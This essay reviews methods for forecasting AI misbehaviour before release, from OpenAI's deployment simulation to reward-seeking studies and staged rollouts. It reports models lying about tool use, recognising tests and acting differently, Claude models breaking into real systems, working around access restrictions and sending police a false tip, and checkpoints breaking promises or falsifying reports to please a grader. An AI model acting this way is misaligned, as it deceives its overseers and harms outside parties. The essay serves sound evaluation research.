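The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions, and most of the other nine are forms of deception. The data, and therefore the forecasts, exclude business customers, programmers who use the models through other software, and conversations with attached files.

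The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, made with conversations from GPT-5.2. All rates are per 100,000 replies. Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a search.

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
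| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team registered its first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

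Because the same grader labels the replies before and after release, the comparison cannot reveal the grader's mistakes. If it missed half of a model's lies both times, the forecast would match the measured rate, but both would be half the true rate.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is fairly easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this rough order right will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that simply assumes GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

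Williams and colleagues measure the size of an error by dividing the larger of the predicted and actual rates by the smaller, so if the actual rate is 10, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error factor of 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 and says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. In 700,000 replies, that would mean about 250 cases instead of the predicted 12.

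The researchers had registered the hypothesis that simulation would forecast better than the previous model's rate, but the results did not support it. Simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. The score measures how improbable the observed count was under each forecast, so common behaviours affect it most. Simulation did much better on lying about tools, but its loss on fabricated facts was slightly larger than that gain. Before the team corrected a copying error (GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts had been entered as 74 instead of 267.7), simulation had scored slightly better overall. Because the result depends so much on two or three categories, one release can hardly settle which method is better.

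The previous rate is a good forecast when little changes, but it cannot predict a change. Simulation came closer to the outcome than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

A developer does not know before release which rates will change, so it matters how often a forecast of a large change comes true. In five categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was more than double or less than half of GPT-5.2's actual rate. The actual rate moved in the predicted direction in three of them. In the other two, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, the simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate rose. OpenAI acknowledges that if the method occasionally makes large errors, a developer who sees a large predicted increase cannot tell whether it is real.

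Simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for, which the rate from the previous release cannot do. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search in step 3 would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, found in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Fitting difficult-prompt scores to real rates

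Before OpenAI had deployment simulation, it relied more on difficult prompts, which are real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. A model's failure rate on these prompts does not predict how often it will misbehave after release. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the difficult prompts about harassment, but the grader found harassment in only 0.063% of its replies after release, a rate about 330 times lower.

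To turn these scores into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a separate line for each category of disallowed content:

ln q = α·ln x + β

Here x is a model's failure rate on the difficult prompts, q is its misbehaviour rate in deployment, and α and β are fitted to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Putting GPT-5.4's failure rate into the formula gives a forecast of its misbehaviour rate in deployment. Williams and colleagues do not mention ballistics, but α and β closely resemble fitting factors.

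As expected, the fits can be inaccurate outside the range of the data. For non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud, the three earlier models failed 11.4%, 16.3% and 7.7% of the prompts, and their deployment rates were 31.0, 23.6 and 13.2 per 100,000. These figures give an α of about 0.8, so halving the failure rate should reduce the deployment rate by about 43%. GPT-5.4 then failed none of the prompts, which was far outside the tested range. The formula predicted a deployment rate of 0.7 per 100,000 and simulation predicted 12.0, while the actual rate was 11.4.

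For violent wrongdoing, the fitted α is about −0.6, so the line predicts that a model that fails more of the prompts will misbehave less in deployment. This is probably because something else changed between the three models, and fitting a line with two unknowns to three data points could not separate that change from the effect of the test score.

Simulation beat these forecasts in 6 of 9 categories. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the team corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they do not call the result confirmatory.

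Simulation's advantage looks larger for predicting only whether a rate will rise or fall. Among comparable cases in which the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where every model had a perfect score, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, simulation was correct in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. Harder extremism prompts might therefore close part of the gap.

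Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is also easier than predicting the rate itself, just as ranking models is easier than predicting their scores. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the simulated rate of harassment rose from 27.5 to 38.6, while the actual rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The simulation correctly predicted an increase, but its forecast for GPT-5.1 was little more than half the actual rate.

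### Was the environment unrealistic, or had the conversations changed?

A simulated rate can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for instance in how the browser tool responds. It can also be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. After release, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by running GPT-5.4 in the simulation again on openings from its own conversations.

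Suppose a behaviour's actual rate is 40, and the simulation gives 10 with the new model's own conversations and 20 with the old model's. The first simulation used the right conversations, so the environment must have made the rate four times too low. Switching to the old model's conversations doubles the simulated rate, so the forecast of 20 is too low by a factor of only 2. A forecast can thus look fairly good because two errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

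For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The prediction for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between its software and the software ChatGPT uses to generate replies, and has since fixed it. It makes sense that calculator hacking was affected most, since it depends on a working browser.

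The conversations mattered less, probably because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same product. When the researchers replayed 100,000 older conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44. Those predictions are still accurate enough to be useful to outside evaluators, who cannot see OpenAI's data. But WildChat also consists of people chatting with a ChatGPT model, so neither comparison shows how accurate predictions would be if a new model gained the ability to control a user's computer.

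An evaluator can estimate the environment error before release by simulating the current model, whose real rate is already known. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 and its actual rate was 56.0, a ratio of 1.49. Multiplying GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 by 1.49 gives 54, much closer to the actual 63.4. The team did not correct its forecasts this way, and the published figures suggest the gain would have been small. For non-violent wrongdoing, the same method makes the forecast worse, moving it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the actual rate was 11.4. Across the nine categories of disallowed content, it reduces the typical error only from about 1.48 to 1.39. The multiplier is another fitting factor, and it works only if the environment distorts both models' behaviour to the same degree.

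OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used the method before release to forecast that 0.056% of the model's replies would be flagged as harassment without the company's other safeguards. The card calls the method "still experimental" and warns of sometimes significant biases.

### Recognising a test and behaving differently because of it

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for the model to recognise. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also searched for metagaming, or any reasoning about how someone might check or grade the work.

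The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated deployments. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution". In many of the real conversations that the copies mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for homework help.

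These percentages measure how well GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when somebody asks it to, given the whole transcript. They do not show that the model noticed the test while it was working, or that it would have acted differently in real use. A model can recognise a competition mathematics problem as a test question and still solve it exactly as it would for a student.

The other two measures are closer to measuring behaviour, because they record what the model wrote during the task. The model stated that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test runs and in 0.018% of real conversations. Metagaming appeared in 62% to 76% of alignment test runs and in 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

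A model that writes "this is probably a test" may still do what it would have done anyway. The researchers had another model read the reasoning and judge how much such thoughts affected the decision. It judged the effect to be larger in alignment tests than in simulated deployments, but written reasoning may not reflect what drove the choice. Comparing the model's behaviour on the same task with and without clues that it is a test would provide stronger evidence.

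In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research wrote that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of alignment tests. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often stated that it was in a test, and the company did not trust the results to represent how it would behave in a real emergency.

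Models can also make the opposite mistake and take real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the systems were real. Making tests look like real use does not prevent this error.

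### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of producing at least one failure. A developer would need to simulate about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

A sample with no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were above 3 in a million, a sample of a million conversations would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time. But a service that handles a billion conversations would have 3,000 failures at that limit, and 100 if the true rate were 1 in 10 million. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

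Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a test in which nothing goes wrong. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful reply to a given prompt its elicitation probability, p. A single reply shows only whether the model failed that time. Estimating p lets evaluators distinguish a prompt that could eventually produce a harmful reply from one that never will, even if neither produced one in the test.

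The riskiest prompt among 100,000 is likely to be riskier than the riskiest among 1,000. To predict by how much, Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as the highest flood in a century, gives conditions under which the top scores follow a straight line:

ψ_n = c + k·ln n

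ψ_n is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and c and k are fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. The formula means that −ln p shrinks by the same ratio each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a probability p of at least 0.0001 of producing a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.01. The values of −ln p are 9.2 and 4.6, so −ln p halves with each tenfold increase in n. It should be 2.3 for one prompt in 10,000, which gives a p of 0.1, and 1.15 for one in 100,000, which gives a p of 0.32. If 100,000 such prompts arrive after release, the developer should expect one that produces a harmful reply about a third of the time, although the worst prompt in the test may have done so only once in 100 attempts.

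The researchers checked this with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and predicted the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. Another method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

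Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled replies repeatedly and searched them for a key ingredient. The average error in that experiment was a factor of only about 1.5.

The method assumes that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the curve, and an unlucky sample can give the fitted line the wrong slope. The largest deployment in the experiments was about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a real one could be a million times larger. Most importantly, the method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers adapt their prompts to the model. The method extrapolates the number of prompts but not their kind, as if a ballistician predicted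 the widest miss in 100,000 shots from 1,000 shots with the same gun and shell.

Estimating a very small p by repeated sampling is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful replies, then weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the copy. Suppose the original gives a harmful reply once in 100,000 attempts and the copy once in 10. A thousand attempts with the copy yield about 100 harmful replies, and if their average weight is 0.0001, the estimate is

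100 × 0.0001 / 1,000 = 0.00001

which is the correct rate. The same number of attempts with the original would probably have yielded none. This is the same arithmetic as reweighting a test suite to match a workplace's mix of tasks. It finds rare replies to the prompts that evaluators already have, but it cannot supply a prompt that nobody has thought of.

### Simulated tools and live systems

The methods described so far apply to single replies. An AI agent that edits files and sends requests over the internet takes many steps, and each one depends on the result of the last. If an agent had a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action at each step, it would take at least one harmful action in 39% of 500-step tasks.

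Replaying such work is harder than replaying chat because the files and websites have changed since the original task, and an unreleased model with access to the live versions could do the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services.

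To measure realism, they showed a GPT-5.4 model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra material, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, that rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. When they simulated GPT-5.4, most misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. This is better evidence than the realism test, because a transcript can look convincing and still leave out whatever provokes bad behaviour.

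*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar compromise at the digital bank Nubank, which tests its customer-service agents in simulation, with invented responses from any tool that depends on stored data. The simulation caught failed tool calls before they reached customers, but the bank still bases its release decisions on results with real customers.

These methods can still fail on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running work failed in new ways during limited use inside the company. The existing tests had missed these failures, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

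Running a model on live systems makes a test realistic but can cause real harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists four kinds of unintended action by Claude models: running commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get round limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

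One of the forms went to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip arrived on 18 July, that the website marked it as spam, and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

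Outside evaluators have had the same trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

These incidents are real outcomes, but they do not give a misbehaviour rate for ordinary use. The rate of 9 in 43 comes from a hacking exercise with the cyber safeguards off. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four break-ins of that severity, but dividing four by 481 million would give a meaninglessly low rate. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no opportunity to break into anything.

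For some actions, evaluators could keep much of the realism and still prevent the harm. A program between the model and the internet could let the model read live pages but block anything it tried to submit, and count the attempt as a failure. The police would never have received the tip, and Anthropic would still have learned that the model would try to send it. But the program would have to simulate the website's reply, so the model's next actions would again depend on how realistic the simulation was.

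## Does the success of ballistics justify trusting AI predictions?

Someone who has seen ballistic coefficients hold up in untested conditions might conclude that AI predictions deserve some of the same trust. None of the ballisticians or AI researchers named above makes this argument, but it is easy to set out:

1. Calibrated ballistic models predict many untested firings well.
2. They do so because the relation between flight conditions and drag stays fixed, ballisticians know and measure the conditions that matter, and crews see their misses and correct them.
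3. AI testing shares these features.
4. Calibrated AI predictions therefore deserve similar trust.

The opening claim is mostly true. Drag coefficients carry over well to other air densities and distances, although the predicted yaw of rifle bullets at long range was wrong. The explanation in step 2 is reasonable, since similarity gives a physical reason for the drag relation to stay fixed. The argument is weakest in claiming that AI testing shares these features, because AI testing shares each of them only in part.

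### Does the relation stay fixed?

In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo used a car to explain why an accurate relation can be fragile. Someone driving on a flat, dry road can measure very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. That relation is good enough for driving at a chosen speed on that road, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it can break down as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo said such a relation has very little autonomy. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have much more, because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens in the others.

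Suppose the engine of a 1,000 kg car pushes it forward with 600 N at a certain pedal position. Rolling resistance is 150 N, and air resistance is 0.5v² newtons, where v is the speed in metres per second. On a flat road the forces balance at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the driver writes that speed next to the pedal position. On a road that climbs 3 m in every 100, gravity pulls the car back with another 294 N, and the same pedal position gives only 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). Both speeds can be calculated from the balance of forces, because the slope adds one term without changing the others.

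Haavelmo distinguished autonomy from persistence, because a relation with little autonomy can hold for years if nothing it depends on happens to change. The slow yearly fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss before 2026 was such a relation. A scaling law fitted to models that share one training method probably has more autonomy. But none of the forecasting methods described earlier has an equivalent of the balance of forces in ballistics that would let a developer calculate how a new training method will change the fitted numbers.

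Economists have a further problem, because the people they study react to policy. In the 1970s, economists compared policies by fitting coefficients to past data, then simulating the economy under a new policy with the same coefficients. Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the coefficients summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. A new policy changes what they expect, so it also changes the coefficients.

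One of Lucas's examples concerns inflation. In a simplified version, a country's output rises above its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected:

output above normal (%) = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If inflation has averaged 2% for years, people expect 2%, and a year of 4% inflation raises output to 1% above normal. An economist with no data on expectations can fit the line 0.5 × inflation − 1 perfectly to these years. According to that line, a permanent rise to 6% inflation would keep output 2% above normal. If the government acts on this prediction and raises inflation to 6%, the prediction will fail, because people will come to expect 6% and output will return to normal.

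Unlike shells, many AI models change in response to tests, because developers use tests in training. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often determines which attempts earn a reward. When a developer changes the grader or adds a safety test to the training, the next model's test scores may relate differently to its behaviour elsewhere.

Defenders of the argument can fairly reply, about predictions for one model, that a released model's weights (its parameters) usually stay the same, much as a shell keeps its shape. But forecasts often concern the next model, which comes from new training, whereas the M483A1 shell hardly changed in a decade.

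### Training that makes a model side with its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested how reinforcement learning changes this relation. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), describes an extreme case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

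Reward-seeking is usually much harder to see. If the grader rewards honesty, a model that wants to please the grader and a model that does what its developers intend will both be honest. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on thousands of machine-written documents, such as invented articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the two preferences were reversed. The documents never described how an AI model behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

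Reversing both preferences matters. If the documents had mentioned only the grader, a model might have inferred that the developers wanted the same thing, and a change in its behaviour could have been an attempt to serve them. With the two parties in conflict, the researchers could measure which one the model followed:

grader gap = rate when the grader wants the behaviour and the other party does not − rate when the preferences are reversed

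In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, then complete a programming task that required the tool. The researchers tested checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

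At four checkpoints, the researchers also measured harmless habits of programming style, such as the use of single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, the company's leadership or an invented EU law. Their preferences changed much less when the grader was not one of the parties, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone.

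Two models that another group had trained to cheat on programming tests provide an independent check. On one style habit, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the first cheating model and 33 for the original model it came from. For the second cheating model and its original, the gaps were 15 and 2 points.

All the o3 results come from one training run, without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks, so they do not show how the released o3 would behave. On two of the four main sets of programming tasks, the rise was smaller and less certain. Training on the documents also produces a new model, and the training may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

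The results from Højmark and colleagues weaken the claim that the relation stays fixed. If an evaluator had tested the late checkpoint only while the model believed the grader rewarded honesty, the measured rate of broken promises would have been 9%. In a product where the model believed that only finished work counted, the rate could be 87%. A ballistician might treat belief as another condition, like yaw, and test more than one value of it, as Højmark and colleagues did. But the effect of the belief grew almost fivefold during training, so measuring it at the early checkpoint would not have predicted its size at the late one.

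Lucas's objection may eventually apply to this method too. In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a commenter asked whether the method works partly because no developer yet uses it in training. If developers did, models might learn to distrust the documents. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models, which might notice that somebody has implanted a belief.

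### Do evaluators know the conditions that matter?

To make a good prediction, an analyst needs a fixed relation and also has to know how the new setting differs from the test and whether that difference affects the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a formal theory of when a researcher may apply an experiment's result to another population. They observed that earlier writers mostly listed what could go wrong and seldom stated the assumptions that would justify applying the result.

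In their first example, researchers run a trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. They draw a diagram in which an arrow means "affects":

- difference between the cities → age
- age → treatment
- age → outcome
- treatment → outcome

The second arrow is there because, outside the trial, older people seek treatment more often. The most important feature of the diagram is a missing arrow, from the difference between the cities to the outcome. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. If so, the effect in New York is

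P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome, z is an age group, and the star marks New York. The term do(x) means that the researchers assigned the treatment instead of letting people choose it.

This is the formula for reweighting a test suite, with age groups in place of kinds of task. Pearl and Bareinboim's second example shows how reweighting can do harm when its assumption is false. In this example, the researchers have not recorded age, only scores on a language test. Older people tend to score higher, but language skill itself has no effect on the treatment. Suppose the treatment helps 60% of people under 50 and 30% of older people, and half the people in both Los Angeles and New York are under 50, so it helps 45% in each city. In Los Angeles, 20% of the younger people and 80% of the older ones score high. In New York, where people learn the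 language sooner, 80% of both groups do.

In Los Angeles the treatment helps 36% of the high scorers, who are mostly older, and 54% of the low scorers. If we reweight these rates for New York, where 80% of people score high, we predict that the treatment will help about 40% of people there. The uncorrected Los Angeles figure of 45% would have been exactly right. But if New Yorkers scored higher because they were older, the true figure would be below 45%. We cannot tell from the test scores alone which of the two explanations is right.

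Task length could mislead an AI evaluator in the same way. A model may do worse on a test suite's long tasks because they are harder, while a company's tasks are long only because its staff write out more background. Reweighting the test results to match the company's task lengths would then lower a forecast that was already correct.

Pearl and Bareinboim also discuss measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about, such as cholesterol for heart disease. Once doctors accept cholesterol as a predictor, manufacturers start selling products that lower it directly. This changes how cholesterol relates to the original treatment, so researchers need new data on that relation. Similarly, a safety score can lose its old meaning once developers train models to improve it.

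*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), which builds on earlier work by Pearl and Bareinboim, gives a complete procedure for deciding whether a result can carry over to a new population. Given a diagram, the procedure either produces a correct formula or establishes that none exists. The difficult part is justifying the diagram. If the two populations might differ in every respect, the diagram has an arrow from the difference to every variable, and the experiment provides no information about the new population.

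Moving a gun to a plateau changes the air density and temperature. The diagram needs no arrow from location to the drag coefficient at a given Mach number and yaw, and both similarity and experiments support omitting it. AI evaluators seldom have such good reasons to omit an arrow.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, give a general reason. They write behaviour in use as

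behaviour = f(model, scaffolding, context)

Scaffolding is everything the developer builds around the model, such as its instructions, memory and tools. Context includes the users, the type of task and the people who oversee the work. In a hypothetical example, two clinics use an identical model. One sends each question straight to the model, while the other requires it to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. When asked about a drug interaction, the first system answers at once, and the second asks for the missing facts. Tests of the model alone can't distinguish the two systems.

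The evidence for this is an experiment on 180 transcripts, using three leading models and four kinds of scaffolding. One set of instructions, meant to make a model help users check its answers, raised one model to the top of the scoring scale but had no measurable effect on another. An evaluator therefore can't measure the benefit of scaffolding on one model and add it to the next model's score.

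Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined 16 test suites used to judge alignment, and none scored whether an answer helps the user to check it. In Haavelmo's terms, a condition has potential influence if changing it would change the outcome, but factual influence in a set of data only if it varied there. If every test uses the same scaffolding, the scaffolding has no factual influence on the scores, however much it matters in a clinic.

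Their formula alone would not distinguish AI from artillery, though. Where a shell lands also depends on the shell, the gun and the weather, and nobody could predict it from the drag coefficient alone. Ballisticians can measure these other conditions, mostly as single numbers, and have equations that combine them. An AI evaluator has no equation for f and cannot reduce a clinic's staff to a few numbers. The evaluator can still test the whole system with the scaffolding it will have in deployment, as OpenAI tries to do with its deployment simulation. So the argument rules out only predictions from tests of the bare model.

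### Can developers see a miss and correct it?

Ballistic predictions are less accurate than the argument suggests. Dickinson wrote in 1967 that an ideal firing table would let a crew hit the target with its first round, but that this seldom happened except by coincidence. With forward observers, who watch where the shells land, a crew could hit the target with the third or fourth round.

Correction works quickly even if nobody knows why the first round missed. Suppose there is no random scatter and the first round lands 200 m short. According to the table, each tenth of a degree of elevation adds 40 m, so the crew raises the gun by half a degree. If each tenth really adds 46 m, the second round lands 30 m too far. The crew lowers the gun by 0.075 degrees, and the third round lands 4.5 m short. Each correction leaves only 15% of the previous miss, even though the crew never fixes the table's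 15% error in the effect of elevation.

Gunners can correct their aim because an observer sees each miss within a minute or so, and the next round is the same kind of shell, fired from the same gun in nearly the same weather. An AI model's mistakes may have less in common, so correcting how it handles one patient's question may not improve its answer to the next.

Developers and regulators can imitate the observer by releasing a system in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Utah let the company Nolla Health use an AI system to write first-time prescriptions for acne. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued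 Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes two other pilots that the state added, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

The first stage has one advantage over artillery observation, which is that the physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. But the stage is short, so it could easily miss rare errors. If the system made a harmful choice for 1 patient in 1,000, there would be only a 10% chance of at least one such choice in the first 100 cases, and a 39% chance in the first 500.

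The weekly sample is mainly useful for detecting change. Suppose physicians check 20 of 1,000 cases a week, and a software update raises the error rate from zero to 1 in 100. They will find the first error after about five weeks on average. By then, around 50 patients will have received a wrong prescription, which may be acceptable for an acne cream.

Reward-seeking would make staged release less reliable, because review is most intensive at the start. If a model's behaviour depended on whether it believed someone was checking, its first 100 cases would look better than the later ones. There is no evidence that Nolla's system does this. As a precaution, reviewers of any such system could choose their sample at random after the model has answered, and give the model no sign of which stage the release is in.

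Some wrong predictions do so much damage the first time that correcting them afterwards is not enough. An AI agent with a one-in-a-million chance, on each task, of causing a billion dollars of damage would have an expected loss of $1,000 a task, yet 500 supervised tasks would have only a 0.05% chance of revealing the problem. Other mistakes are irreversible. If a developer publishes a model's weights and then discovers that the model helps people make weapons, the developer cannot recall the copies. Correction also fails when nobody notices the error, which is likely if users rely on the system because they can't judge its answers themselves.

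An artillery crew firing near its own troops can aim the first round well beyond them and bring later rounds closer. The equivalent for AI is to limit what a system can do until there is evidence about its errors, as Utah's short list of treatments does. The limit means early errors do less harm, but it also means that success with acne creams is weak evidence about how the system would perform with stronger drugs.

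### A forecast that works without known equations

The best argument for trusting AI forecasts is that a forecasting method can be reliable without anyone understanding why it works, provided that forecasters keep checking it on new releases and adjusting it. This argument doesn't depend on the success of ballistics.

Lucas's paper, surprisingly, supports this. Lucas thought economic forecasters were unquestionably successful in the short term, even though their practice did not match their theory. They often refitted their equations. If recent predictions had all been too high, they lowered the equation's constant by the average error. With such adjustments, users of one leading model, the Wharton model, issued better forecasts than its published equations gave.

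Mukundan and colleagues make a related point about AI systems that assess people. When two quantities are correlated because they share a cause, one can help to forecast the other within a specified setting. Explaining an outcome or deciding how to change it requires knowledge of causes, but not every prediction does.

Suppose a forecaster publishes a range before each release and claims that the result will fall inside it 90% of the time. Three successes in three releases would prove little, because a method that was right only half the time would have a 12.5% chance of doing the same. For ten out of ten, that chance falls to 0.1%, but with a release every two months, ten would take nearly two years. Forecasting 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each release helps, but these are not 20 independent checks, because one fault in the simulated environment can distort many of the results.

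A forecaster with a record like that would have good reason to expect success on the next release. The success of ballistics would add almost nothing to that reason, and it can't substitute for a missing record.

Lucas's analysis also shows how far ahead such trust should reach. To explain why refitting worked, Lucas used a model in which the coefficients drift at random:

new coefficient = old coefficient + random change

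The typical error grows with the square root of the number of releases ahead, without limit. If the typical change from one release to the next is 1 unit, the typical error is 1 unit for the next release, 2 for the fourth and 10 for the hundredth. A method that predicts the next model very well can therefore be useless for predicting models several years away.

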